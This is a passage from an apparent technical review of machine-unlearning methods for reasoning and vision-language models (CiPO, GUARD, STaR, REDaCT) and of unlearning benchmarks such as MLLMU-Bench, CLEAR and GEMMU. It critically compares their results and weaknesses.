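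The results also varied widely with the data and the model. Unlearning the smallest R-TOFU forget set did the most damage to general knowledge, cutting MMLU accuracy from 52% to 37%. When R²MU was used to remove facts about real people from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model stopped writing a reasoning segment and its accuracy on retained people fell from 78% to 26%, so the mathematics term doesn't protect every model at every setting.

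None of these experiments shows R²MU forgetting strongly while still producing readable traces about the forgotten topic. Yan and colleagues locate the problem at the end of the reasoning segment, where the model should close the trace and begin its answer. They found that its predictions had drifted far from the original ones by that point. This may explain why traces never end, but the analysis covers one model and one forget set, and the drift could be a result of collapse instead of its cause. A simpler explanation is that the objective pushes the model's activations on forgotten topics toward a random direction and includes no example of what the model should write instead.

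## Methods that replace the reasoning trace

Like R²MU, some other methods never show the model what to write in place of the forgotten content. Yan and colleagues argue that earlier losses for reasoning models suppress this content without controlling the rest of the output. Four methods from 2026 try to control what the model writes instead. CiPO and GUARD train a replacement into the weights, while STaR and REDaCT leave the weights unchanged and intervene during generation.

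### What earlier losses leave open

Yan and colleagues took three measurements on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after unlearning R-TOFU's 1% split.

For gradient ascent, they sorted words into protected facts, alternative facts and refusals, then tracked how much probability each group gained or lost over the output. Most of the probability taken from the protected facts went to alternative facts, with a peak near the answer, and hardly any went to refusals. This explains why such models make things up. When asked about the genre of an invented author, Nikolai Abilov, the model answered "Kazakhstani literature" and credited him with a Man Booker Prize.

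For refusal training, Yan and colleagues scored how closely the trace and the answer each resembled a refusal. In a well-trained model, both scores should be high, but most outputs scored low. They take this to mean that the model attaches a refusal to a trace that still leaks. Low scores could also mean that the model often doesn't refuse at all, and their printed example supports this reading because it names a genre in both the trace and the answer. Their diagnosis also fits Reasoned IDK less well than the other methods, because Reasoned IDK supplies a replacement trace.

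The measurement on R²MU is the drift near the closing think tag described in the previous section.

### Scoring the reply

Yan and colleagues' quality score, the natural forgetting response score, has this form for $N$ outputs:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\frac{s_i^{\text{trace}} + s_i^{\text{facts}}}{2}$$

The gate $g_i$ is 0 if the output has no closing tag, a trace under 20 tokens, an answer under 2 tokens, too much repetition, or too many malformed characters. Otherwise it is 1, and GPT-5.4-mini gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for how natural the trace is and one for avoiding made-up facts.

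Human annotators agreed with the judge's pass or fail verdict on all 100 outputs they checked. However, it isn't clear how the judge could tell correct facts from made-up ones when giving the second mark, because it is given the question and the output but not the correct answer. The model states specific facts about invented people both before unlearning and after gradient ascent. Its overall quality score before unlearning was 0.98, but its average mark for avoiding made-up facts after gradient ascent was 1.03 out of 5.

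The score also assumes that refusing is the right behaviour. CiPO trains the model to do exactly what the second mark penalises.

### CiPO: training on an invented alternative

CiPO replaces each forgotten fact with a false one. The original model writes a plausible wrong answer to each forget-set question and then a trace that leads to it. For example, one R-TOFU question is about the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The correct answer is Wei-Jun Chen. The replacement answer is Shun-Lin Kao, and its trace presents Kao's birthday and his books on leadership as remembered facts. Li and colleagues have the model write the replacements itself so that they match its usual style, which should make training more stable.

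Training starts with a warm-up in which the model simply learns to produce the replacements. On each later pass $t$, the current model answers the forget-set questions again. The program pairs each new output $y_{t-1}$ with the fixed replacement $y^*$ and trains the model to prefer the replacement:

$$\ell_t = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log \pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid q) - \gamma\right) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q) + \omega\,\ell_r$$

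Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the replacement becomes more likely per token than the model's own output, and $\gamma$ sets how large the gap should be. The second term rewards the replacement directly, and $\ell_r$ is the usual loss on the retain set. Both $y^*$ and $y_{t-1}$ include the trace as well as the answer.

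The model's leaks change as it trains, so training against a fixed set of bad examples would soon penalise wording it no longer uses. When Li and colleagues stopped refreshing the examples, forgetting got much worse. The warm-up alone produced almost no forgetting, so teaching the model a false alternative isn't enough.

On the repaired 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CiPO scored 0.52 to 0.55 for answer forgetting and 0.45 to 0.61 for trace forgetting across the three splits. These scores may understate its effect, because the false answer about Kao repeats the true one word for word except for the name, and R-TOFU's scores count that overlap as remembering. GSM8K accuracy fell from 62% to between 56% and 61%, and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

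The test on real public figures is easier to interpret because a judge checked whether the answers were correct. CiPO cut accuracy on the forgotten people from 80% to 32% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 82% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The trace leak scores fell from 0.79 to 0.44 and from 0.87 to 0.48. Accuracy on retained people stayed at 81% and 74%, higher than with any other method tested. Both models still answered about a third of the questions about the forgotten people correctly, although Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that CiPO removes the knowledge completely.

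A false answer avoids the refusal that shows an attacker whose data the developer removed. But a real person who asks a company to delete her date of birth probably doesn't want its model to state a wrong one with a confident explanation. A model retrained without the date might also guess wrong, but nobody would have trained it to prefer a particular wrong date.

### GUARD: learning a refusal, then distilling it

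GUARD trains the model to reason briefly, notice that it lacks the information and decline. It has three stages:

1. *Rewriting.* The model answers each forget-set question, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites the output. The rewriter keeps the style of the reasoning but removes the protected facts, adds no substitutes and ends with a refusal.
2. *Guidance.* The program adds a short sequence of learned vectors, called guidance tokens, to the end of the prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors until the otherwise frozen model produces the rewritten outputs.
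3. *Distillation.* A copy of the model learns to make the same predictions without the guidance tokens. Training changes the copy through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights.

The guidance stage uses this loss on forget-set questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{trace}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{closing tag and answer})$$

Each CE is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in that part. In an output with 90 trace tokens and 10 answer tokens, averaging over all 100 tokens would give the answer a tenth of the weight, but this loss gives it half. A second term keeps the guided model's predictions on retained questions close to those of the unguided model. The distillation loss is the KL divergence between the guided model's predictions and the copy's, on an equal mix of forgotten and retained questions.

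Yan and colleagues split the work this way because, they argue, training the weights directly on the rewritten outputs conflicts with what the weights already recall. Their published ablations don't test the direct route, so it's unclear how much the guidance stage helps. They do show that both halves of the loss matter. According to their text, training the guidance on the answer alone left trace forgetting at 0.14, and training it on the trace alone left answer forgetting at 0.36. (The labels in their table are the other way round.)

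With the full method on the 5% split, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.84 for answer forgetting, 0.62 for trace forgetting and 0.85 for quality. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86, 0.70 and 0.90. The Llama model's average on MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA fell from 0.48 to 0.47. The Llama model's quality score was higher on the 1% split, at 0.92, but elsewhere the paper gives the same score to the rewritten training examples, so it may not describe the model's own outputs.

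GPT-5.4-mini wrote the training targets, helped choose the best version of the guidance tokens and judged the results. Using one model for all three could favour GUARD, but two other judges gave slightly higher quality scores, and the method still worked when the target model did the rewriting itself.

Prompt attacks had a modest effect. Answer forgetting stayed at 0.78 or above when the attacker reworded questions, used role-play or had three turns to extract the fact. Quality fell further, to 0.68 under the three-turn attack.

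GUARD also worked on harmful requests. Yan and colleagues rewrote 230 unsafe outputs as refusals, and the average safety score on three tests rose from 0.45 to 0.96 for the Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.96 for the Qwen model. This is closer to ordinary safety training than to forgetting, since the goal is a refusal and they did not check whether the models could still produce the harmful details.

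### STaR: blocking words as the model writes

STaR begins with a classifier that estimates whether a question concerns the forget set. If so, the program looks up the most similar forget-set entry, extracts its key phrases as a forbidden list and adds a safety instruction to the prompt. It then adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens throughout the trace and the answer. For a token $v$ whose meaning is close to a forbidden phrase $f$, the score falls in proportion to the similarity:

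$$\tilde{\ell}(v) = \ell(v) - \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(v, f)$$

If a token would complete a forbidden phrase, its score becomes $-\infty$ and the model can't choose it. If "historical fiction" is on the list of forbidden phrases for Carmen, a model that has written "historical" can't write "fiction" next.

Even with a list of forbidden tokens, the model could still write "novels set in the past", so STaR also checks whole outputs. If an output is too close to the forgotten content, STaR adds the offending tokens to the list and generates again. If the output is safe but reads badly, STaR replaces it with a standard refusal.

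On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, STaR scored 0.84 to 0.88 for answer forgetting and 0.63 to 0.68 for trace forgetting across the three splits. Rewording the questions lowered answer forgetting on the 1% split only from 0.88 to 0.82, a much smaller drop than for gradient ascent or refusal training. Zhou and colleagues also measured the worst leak across ordinary decoding, LessThink and ZeroThink:

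$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \max_{d}\ \text{leakage under decoding mode } d$$

STaR scored 0.67 to 0.70, against at most 0.56 for the other methods.

The membership test from the earlier section on traces shows why STaR needs both kinds of blocking. With hard blocking alone, answer forgetting was 0.93, but a classifier using the answers scored 0.70 at telling forgotten questions from retained ones, where 0.5 is chance. With soft blocking alone, the classifier's score fell to 0.51, but answer forgetting also fell, to 0.62. The full method scored 0.88 for answer forgetting and 0.51 on the membership test, though the membership score rose to 0.62 when the classifier used traces instead of answers.

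STaR's utility scores of 0.93 to 0.95 can't be compared with those of other methods. Other researchers measured utility of 0.72 to 0.79, before any unlearning, for Llama models trained on the same data. STaR is a filter that doesn't change the weights, so it has no obvious way to improve answers about retained authors. Zhou and colleagues probably calculated utility differently for STaR than for the baselines, whose scores match those in R-TOFU.

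### REDaCT: cutting the trace at the first leak

REDaCT lets the model finish its output, finds the first sentence that leaks, and makes the model continue from just before it. It needs two trained parts, a leak detector and a corrective embedding, which is a short sequence of learned vectors.

The detector is a version of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. It takes the question, the sentence to classify and up to two sentences before it, which help when the leak depends on a pronoun such as "she". Maccoby and Wang trained it on traces in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had marked the first leaking sentence, along with retained traces and refusals labelled as safe. An extra loss term makes leaks score well above refusals, because flagging REDaCT's own refusals would trigger needless repeats. The detector found the leak in time in every trace from the two smaller splits and in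 398 of the 400 from the largest.

The corrective embedding consists of 16 vectors, and the same 16 serve every question in a forget set. To train them, the program takes a trace up to its first leak, adds the vectors and measures the cross-entropy of three possible continuations: a refusal, the original leak and a stretch of reasoning about a retained author. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \max(0,\ m_f - \mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}}) + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - m_r)$$

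with $m_f = 5$ and $m_r = 1$. The first term makes the refusal likely. The second makes the leak unlikely, but only until its loss reaches 5. Unlike gradient ascent, this term therefore has a limit. The last term keeps ordinary reasoning fairly likely and stops once its loss is down to 1, so that text about some other author doesn't become more likely than the refusal.

If the three losses are 0.2, 3 and 1.5, the total is $0.2 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.7$, and most of it comes from the leak. Once the leak's loss passes 5, its term is zero and training concentrates on the refusal. In tests, setting $m_r$ to 0 led to more made-up answers, and setting it to 3 or more led to more reasoning collapse.

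Maccoby and Wang illustrate the method with the question "Who wrote *Crimson Horizon*?":

1. The model writes a complete output. Its trace begins "Let me think about this." and then recalls that Evelyn Desmet wrote the book.
2. The detector passes the first sentence and flags the second, because its estimated probability of a leak is above 0.5.
3. The program deletes the second sentence and everything after it, including the answer, and puts the 16 vectors after "Let me think about this."
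4. The model continues from there. It closes the trace and says that it doesn't have enough information about *Crimson Horizon*.
5. The detector checks the new trace and then the new answer. Neither leaks, so the user receives them.

If the new trace had leaked, the program would have cut it again, for up to three rounds. After the third round, it accepts the trace even if the trace still leaks. If the answer leaks, the program makes one more attempt. One round was always enough in tests on the largest split, but a developer worried about attackers might prefer to return a fixed refusal when the limit is reached.

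With REDaCT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, no answer leaked and every answer was a coherent refusal. Trace forgetting was at least 0.977, and utility stayed within 0.016 of its original value. The results on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were similar, though utility fell slightly more, from 0.652 to 0.618. On new questions that combined facts from several forget-set answers, again no answer leaked, and trace forgetting was at least 0.921.

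The detector checks one sentence at a time, so it may miss a leak spread over several. A trace could describe the old war in each of Carmen's novels without any single sentence revealing her genre.

Maccoby and Wang believe that REDaCT is the first inference-time unlearning method to intervene inside the reasoning trace. They don't cite STaR, which appeared earlier, in January 2026, and also changes the trace during generation. R-MUSE, a method for models that reason about images, also works at inference time. REDaCT may still be the first to cut a trace at a leaking sentence and continue it from a learned embedding.

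### How the four compare

All four methods have results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on R-TOFU's 10% split. The results come from different versions of that model and different judges, so small differences between methods mean little.

| | CiPO | GUARD | STaR | REDaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intended reply | A false fact | A refusal | Text without the forbidden content, or a refusal | A refusal |
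| Answer forgetting | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.00 (own measure) |
| Trace forgetting | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.98 (own measure) |
| Reasoning tests | GSM8K: 62% to 59% | Average of three tests: 0.48 to 0.47 (5% split) | None | None |
| Extra work per question | None | None | Classifier, word filter and output check | Detector, and a second generation if it finds a leak |

REDaCT's lead in trace forgetting is smaller than it looks. Its 0.98 comes from a language-model judge alone, while the other scores also include R-TOFU's measures of overlap with the original trace. Maccoby and Wang report those measures separately, as 0.52 and 0.77 after subtraction from 1. Combining them with the judge's score in R-TOFU's formula gives

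$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{0.52} + \dfrac{1}{0.77} + \dfrac{1}{0.98}} \approx 0.71$$

which is still the highest of the four, but much closer to the rest.

Only GUARD has a published quality score, and that score would be a poor measure for some of the other methods. The trace in the *Crimson Horizon* example ends up as one short sentence, well under the score's 20-token minimum, so it would score zero even though it is readable. REDaCT avoids collapse partly by ending the reasoning early.

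The evidence that reasoning survives unlearning is strongest for CiPO and GUARD. In principle, STaR and REDaCT should affect a maths problem only if their classifiers mistake it for a question about the forget set. REDaCT's detector raised no false alarms on retained authors in the timing test, but its training data contained no mathematics.

Training GUARD on the 1% split took about 29 minutes on one A100 GPU, and the finished model needs no additional processing. CiPO also needs none once trained, but its training requires new outputs for the whole forget set on every pass after the warm-up. Zhou and colleagues report that STaR took half an hour to run on the benchmark, while methods that retrain the weights took 6 to 9 hours. That comparison favours STaR, since a provider trains the model once but has to run the filter on every question. REDaCT added 5.9% to response time on forgotten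 questions and 0.8% on retained ones. A provider also has to hold back each output until the detector has checked it, so users couldn't watch the trace as the model writes it.

### If someone obtains the weights

STaR and REDaCT delete nothing from the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter and read the forgotten facts. Maccoby and Wang accept this. They describe REDaCT as "an inference-time mitigation rather than parameter-level deletion" and argue that its advantage is practical, since a provider can add it to a running service without retraining the model. That is a fair defence for a company that keeps its weights private and only needs to suppress certain outputs, but it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, such as the ones in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues recommend STaR for situations that require "prompt and reliable data deletion",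 which it can't provide.

Both methods also store the information in a new place. STaR looks up forbidden phrases in the forget set, so the provider has to keep the records that someone asked it to delete. REDaCT's detector doesn't need the records after training, but anyone who obtained it could test guesses about Carmen by checking which sentences it flags.

CiPO and GUARD change the weights, but that doesn't show that they removed any facts. Neither has a published relearning test, and GUARD was attacked only through the prompt. GUARD's forgetting may be shallow, because its guidance stage produces refusals from a frozen model that still contains every fact, and the distilled copy is trained to imitate those outputs. The copy could learn when to refuse without losing the facts. If a developer released the adapter as a separate file, removing it would restore the original model. After CiPO,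 accuracy on real people is still about a third, so some facts are accessible without any attack on the weights.

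## Benchmarks for unlearning in vision-language models

Someone can ask a vision-language model about Carmen by showing it her photograph instead of naming her, so a benchmark for these models has to include more than TOFU does. The model must be shown to know facts about her before unlearning, because otherwise a wrong answer afterwards isn't evidence that it forgot them. Some questions about those facts should identify her by picture and others by name. Some of her pictures must be kept out of the unlearning data, because a model could stop responding to one portrait and still recognise her in another. The benchmark also has to test whether the model retains its other skills and its knowledge of other people.

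Two benchmarks from 2024, MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, try to do this with invented people. *CUSE*, a method from October 2026, still reports results on MLLMU-Bench. More specialised benchmarks include UMU-Bench for the gap between image and text questions, FIUBench and PPU-Bench for faces and personal facts, MMUBench for visual concepts such as public figures and cartoon characters, RMLLMU-Bench for reasoning traces, and ICU-Bench for sequences of deletion requests.

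### MLLMU-Bench

In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) took 500 portraits from a website that generates faces of people who don't exist and had GPT-4o invent a biography for each. They added 153 profiles of real celebrities. They describe 14 questions per profile, half with the picture and half without, but their total of 20,754 questions works out at 18 for each of the 1,153 images: ten multiple-choice, four open and four cloze questions, in which the model fills in a blank.

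One of the invented people is Clara Schaefer, a software engineer in Munich who studied at ETH Zurich and has a parrot called Kiwi. She passes through the benchmark like this:

1. *Planting.* The experimenters fine-tune a model on every invented person's portrait, with questions and answers from the biography.
2. *Forget set.* They choose 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people, including Clara, and unlearn them. Then they show the model her portrait and ask for her profession.
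3. *Test set.* An image generator redraws her face in another pose, and GPT-4o rewords the questions or writes new ones.
4. *Retain set.* The model answers questions about everyone else, such as Amelia Kuznetsov, an environmental scientist who makes pottery.
5. *Celebrity set.* It answers questions about real people, whom it met before the fine-tuning.

After gradient ascent, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that Clara was an environmental scientist. After KL minimisation, it still gave the right profession and used Clara's name, which the question hadn't mentioned. When a system prompt forbade personal information, the model declined the question but still filled in the parrot's name. Gradient ascent also damaged the answers about Amelia. The model replied "1000000" when asked for her favourite hobby.

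The scoring counts any wrong answer about Clara as forgetting. After gradient difference, the model answered the question about her profession with "What is the name of the person?????", and Liu and colleagues labelled this as unlearned. They name random guessing as the ideal for multiple choice, though. They also trained a model on the retain set alone as the reference for NPO, but did not include its scores in their results table. A newer method paper, *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), still treats lower scores on the forget and test sets as stronger suppression.

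Fine-tuning taught LLaVA only some of the facts. In the 10% experiment, before any unlearning, it correctly answered 49% of the multiple-choice questions and 27% of the cloze questions about the forget set. Guessing among the four options would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent then lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 5 points on the forget set, 5 on the retain set and 9 on the celebrities. On a second model, Idefics2-8B, the drops were 17, 9 and 11 points, so forgetting was somewhat more selective.

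The results for the 5% experiment are less trustworthy. LLaVA's multiple-choice scores on the test and retain sets match Idefics2's to two decimal places before unlearning, after gradient ascent and after KL minimisation. Two different models are very unlikely to match that often, so some of these numbers are probably copying errors.

### CLEAR

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds images of TOFU's 200 authors to its 4,000 text questions. The team generated 2,000 faces and matched them to the authors by age, gender and ethnicity. An image generator then drew each author in scenes that GPT-4 had devised from TOFU's questions, and GPT-4o wrote captions. This produced 3,770 pairs of images and captions. For example, one picture shows Chukwu Akabueze smiling in front of a Lagos market, and another shows the same author holding a trophy from the Nigerian Writers Award.

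These scenes can reveal facts. For an author called Jaime Vasquez, the generator was instructed to include his date of birth in the background. If it did, a model could read the date from the picture without recognising him.

The forget set in Dontsov and colleagues' benchmark contains 2, 10 or 20 authors. To check for wider damage, the benchmark adds 150 real celebrities' faces and a set of general questions about pictures. Dontsov and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the forget set and published its scores. The forget score is the harmonic mean of word overlap, the probability of the right answer, and the truth ratio. With 20 authors to forget, a LLaVA model scored 0.35 before unlearning and the comparison model scored 0.19. A model can therefore get more than half of the original score without any memory of these people. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient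 difference, KL minimisation or RMU all scored zero on the forget set, well below the comparison model, and zero on the retain set.

A second score measures how closely the unlearned model's truth ratios match the comparison model's. TOFU uses a p-value for this. Dontsov and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the data and found that the p-value didn't rise steadily as the models approached the full one. They replaced it with 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. On this scale the model scored 0.85 before unlearning, and none of the eleven methods tested scored higher.

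The two recommended methods both scored 0.84. One is LLMU, which combines gradient ascent, training to answer "I don't know" and a penalty for drifting on retained data. The other is direct preference optimisation, which teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The methods lowered the forget score to 0.25 and 0.22, close to the comparison model's 0.19, but did not bring the distribution of truth ratios any closer to that model's.

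Huo and colleagues later tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO on both benchmarks, and the results varied more on CLEAR. On that benchmark, KL minimisation cut LLaVA's accuracy on image questions about forgotten authors from 63% to 40%, but left Qwen2-VL-7B's at 67%. The four methods' results spanned 17 points on LLaVA and 12 on Qwen, compared with 3 and 9 on MLLMU-Bench. But on both benchmarks, the methods ranked differently depending on the model. CLEAR's original results are also inconsistent. After unlearning both images and text, gradient difference has a retain score of zero in one table and 0.51 in another, apparently for the same set-up.

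*PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs invented people with event scenes, so a developer can try to remove an event as well as a person.

### Forgetting a person or forgetting a picture

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that these benchmarks can make unlearning look better than it is. They introduce a replacement, GEMMU, that covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits.

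Their first criticism is that researchers often test forgetting on the same images they used to unlearn. A landmark such as Tokyo Tower looks different from every angle, so a model that has learned to fail on five photographs of it may still recognise it in a sixth. Reusing the training data may be acceptable for a password, which is a single exact string. Reuse can also inflate the retain score, because a model can memorise the answers to the retained examples it trains on.

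None of the eight earlier benchmarks reviewed holds out data for both the forget set and the retain set. CLEAR holds out none, although it has 15 to 20 pictures of each author. MLLMU-Bench uses altered portraits to test the people to be forgotten, but original portraits to test the retained people. It contains an altered portrait of each of its 500 invented people, so its designers could have tested both groups on new pictures.

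GEMMU uses five images of each concept for training and ten others for testing, and rewords the questions. In Chew and colleagues' plots, models do worse on the forget set's training images than on new images of the same concepts, and better on the retain set's training images than on new ones. The gap between training and new images is much larger for questions with images than for text-only questions.

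MLLMU-Bench's older results give a rough idea of how much unlearning overfits to particular pictures. In the 10% experiment, gradient difference lowered Idefics2's multiple-choice accuracy by 18 points on the original portraits and questions but only 8 on the altered ones. Part of that gap exists because Idefics2 started 6 points lower on the altered versions, so its accuracy had less room to fall. On LLaVA, both drops were about 8 points, so this overfitting doesn't affect every model equally.

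### Planted and pretrained knowledge

The second criticism is that a model learns about Clara in a short burst of fine-tuning, from one portrait and a few sentences, whereas it learns about a real celebrity during pretraining, from many sources that connect her to other people and events. Unlearning methods that run training backwards may work well on knowledge from fine-tuning but badly on knowledge from pretraining.

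Chew and colleagues compared real faces with CLEAR's invented authors, and real landmarks with invented ones, using NPO with the same settings throughout. On both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, accuracy on planted facts fell sharply within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on pretrained facts declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged the results of eight methods, because some methods caused very little forgetting and others broke the model.

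They also offer a proof that removing pretrained knowledge must cost something. Suppose the model's score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$. If moving the weights by one unit can change that score by at most $K$, the weights must move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$. Now assume that such a move can improve other knowledge by at most $\varepsilon d$, and that it always costs at least $\mu d^2/2$. The net loss of other knowledge is then at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon d$, and putting in the smallest possible $d$ gives

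$$\text{loss of other knowledge} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon < \mu\gamma/2K$. With $K = \mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, lowering the target score by 0.4 costs at least 0.04, and lowering it by 0.8 costs at least 0.24. Twice the forgetting costs six times as much.

For planted knowledge, they argue, the cost can be zero, since a developer can undo the fine-tuning and return to the original weights.

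The proof adds less than the experiment does, because it assumes most of what it is meant to show. The assumed penalty $\mu d^2/2$ already means that any change to the weights harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Returning to the original weights removes planted knowledge at zero penalty, but it wouldn't pass the older benchmarks. It would delete Amelia as well as Clara, and MLLMU-Bench requires the model to retain Amelia.

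### One training setting for every method

Five of the eight earlier benchmarks, including MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, train every method with the same settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Chew and colleagues compared RMU and KL minimisation on LLaVA at two shared learning rates. RMU clearly outperformed KL minimisation at $10^{-5}$, where KL minimisation did almost nothing, but KL minimisation did better by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A benchmark that uses a single shared learning rate could therefore rank either method first, depending on the rate chosen.

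Training toward "I don't know" was just as sensitive to the learning rate. On Qwen's knowledge of fruits, three rates up to $10^{-4}$ produced essentially no forgetting after eight passes, but $2 \times 10^{-4}$ worked.

The learning rate may explain some of CLEAR's results, since Dontsov and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for every method. At that rate, the forget score barely changed under "I don't know" training or SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere. In GEMMU's search on LLaVA, these two methods worked best at rates 20 and 10 times higher, respectively. Gradient ascent, which destroyed the model on CLEAR, worked best at a tenth of CLEAR's rate. The learning rate doesn't explain everything, though, because KL minimisation at $10^{-5}$ destroyed the model on CLEAR but had almost no effect on GEMMU.

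### How far the rankings moved

For GEMMU, Chew and colleagues tuned each method separately, using only the training images. The table compares the methods that both benchmarks tested. The CLEAR columns run from 0 to 1, and the GEMMU columns are percentages. Each GEMMU figure is the unweighted average of six published scores on new examples, covering multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open-answer questions, each with and without an image.

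| Method | CLEAR, forget | CLEAR, retain | GEMMU LLaVA, forget | GEMMU LLaVA, retain | GEMMU Qwen, forget | GEMMU Qwen, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.51 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 62.6 | 7.6 | 61.2 |
| SCRUB | 0.36 | 0.52 | 36.6 | 67.8 | 16.4 | 75.4 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.33 | 0.51 | 36.6 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 67.2 |
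| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 23.6 | 57.6 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 33.3 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 69.4 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | 0.51 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.14 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 34.5 |

Gradient difference, which wiped out the retain score on CLEAR, ranked first of nine methods on LLaVA and second on Qwen. SCRUB, which had forgotten nothing on CLEAR, ranked fourth on LLaVA and first on Qwen. LLMU, one of the two methods CLEAR recommended, fell to seventh on LLaVA and sixth on Qwen because it damaged retained knowledge about as much as the target knowledge. NPO ranked last on both models for the same reason. The ninth method, MANU, which prunes neurons, had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench but ranked only sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen here.

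Chew and colleagues changed the data, the source of the knowledge, the test images and the tuning all at once. The old ranking doesn't hold under these new conditions, but the results don't show which flaw was responsible.

GEMMU's ranking also has a bias, which favors methods that train on retained answers. It subtracts the average forget score from the average retain score, and several methods raised the retain score above its starting point. After "I don't know" training, LLaVA's accuracy on retained fill-in-the-blank questions with images rose from 40% to 88%. The test images and wording are new, but the facts are the same as in training, so a method that trains on retained answers can raise the score by teaching them to the model. Gradient ascent and NPO, which came last, don't train on retained answers. The average also hides losses. Gradient difference cut LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy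 on retained images from 72% to 48%.

The separate image and text scores are more informative than the average. After RMU, Qwen answered 2% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to identify the target from an image, but 84% when the question named the target. Image questions alone would not have shown that RMU left nearly all the facts in the model and disrupted only its ability to recall them from an image.

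### What invented people can show

The best argument for using invented people is that researchers can easily train a comparison model that never saw the people to be forgotten. As with TOFU, this only requires repeating a short fine-tuning run without them, while retraining a large model without one real celebrity would cost far too much. Dontsov and colleagues add that a real face may already be in the model's pretraining data, which would confound the measurement, and that researchers can share synthetic portraits without exposing anyone.

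GEMMU lacks a comparison model that never learned the targets, which weakens its results. After unlearning with gradient difference, LLaVA correctly answered 4% of multiple-choice questions about forgotten images and none of the text versions. The questions have four options, so a model that had never learned about the targets would get about a quarter of them right by guessing. The unlearned model must be avoiding the right answer or failing to choose an option. GEMMU ranks methods higher for these below-chance scores, but a comparison model would have shown that they are abnormal.

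Tests on invented people are much weaker evidence about real deletion requests. A person who wants a company to forget her usually appears in the pretraining data, perhaps in many documents and photographs, and GEMMU's matched tests suggest that such knowledge takes longer to remove. Dontsov and colleagues also expect current methods to struggle more with real faces than with their synthetic ones.

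A developer therefore learns more from a failure on invented people than from a success. If a well-tuned method can't remove facts that a model recently learned from one portrait, it probably can't remove facts about a celebrity. If it can, the developer still has to test it on real people, and without a comparison model it will be hard to distinguish remaining memory from a lucky guess. Mixing invented people into the pretraining data would combine the two approaches, but it would take far more compute than fine-tuning, and neither MLLMU-Bench nor CLEAR does it.

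## Whether unlearning in text carries over to images

Text is cheaper to collect and train on than images. If someone asks a company to delete what its model knows about Carmen, the easiest response is to apply a standard unlearning loss to written questions that name her. This also protects her when a user uploads her portrait only if the unlearning carries over from text to images, which is called cross-modal transfer.

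### Two routes to the same fact

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) call the language model inside a vision-language model a bottleneck because both images and text pass through it. They therefore propose that unlearning in the language model, using only text, should carry over to images.

The rival account starts from the same design. Text-only training sends no picture through the encoder or projector, so it can't change either of them. They still produce the same vectors for Carmen's portrait, which differ from the vectors for her name. The language model might therefore stop connecting her name to her genre but still connect her portrait to it.

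A simplified model of recall makes the difference clearer. Suppose the language model works out which person $e$ an input $x$ refers to, then looks up the answer $a$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\,P(a \mid e)$$

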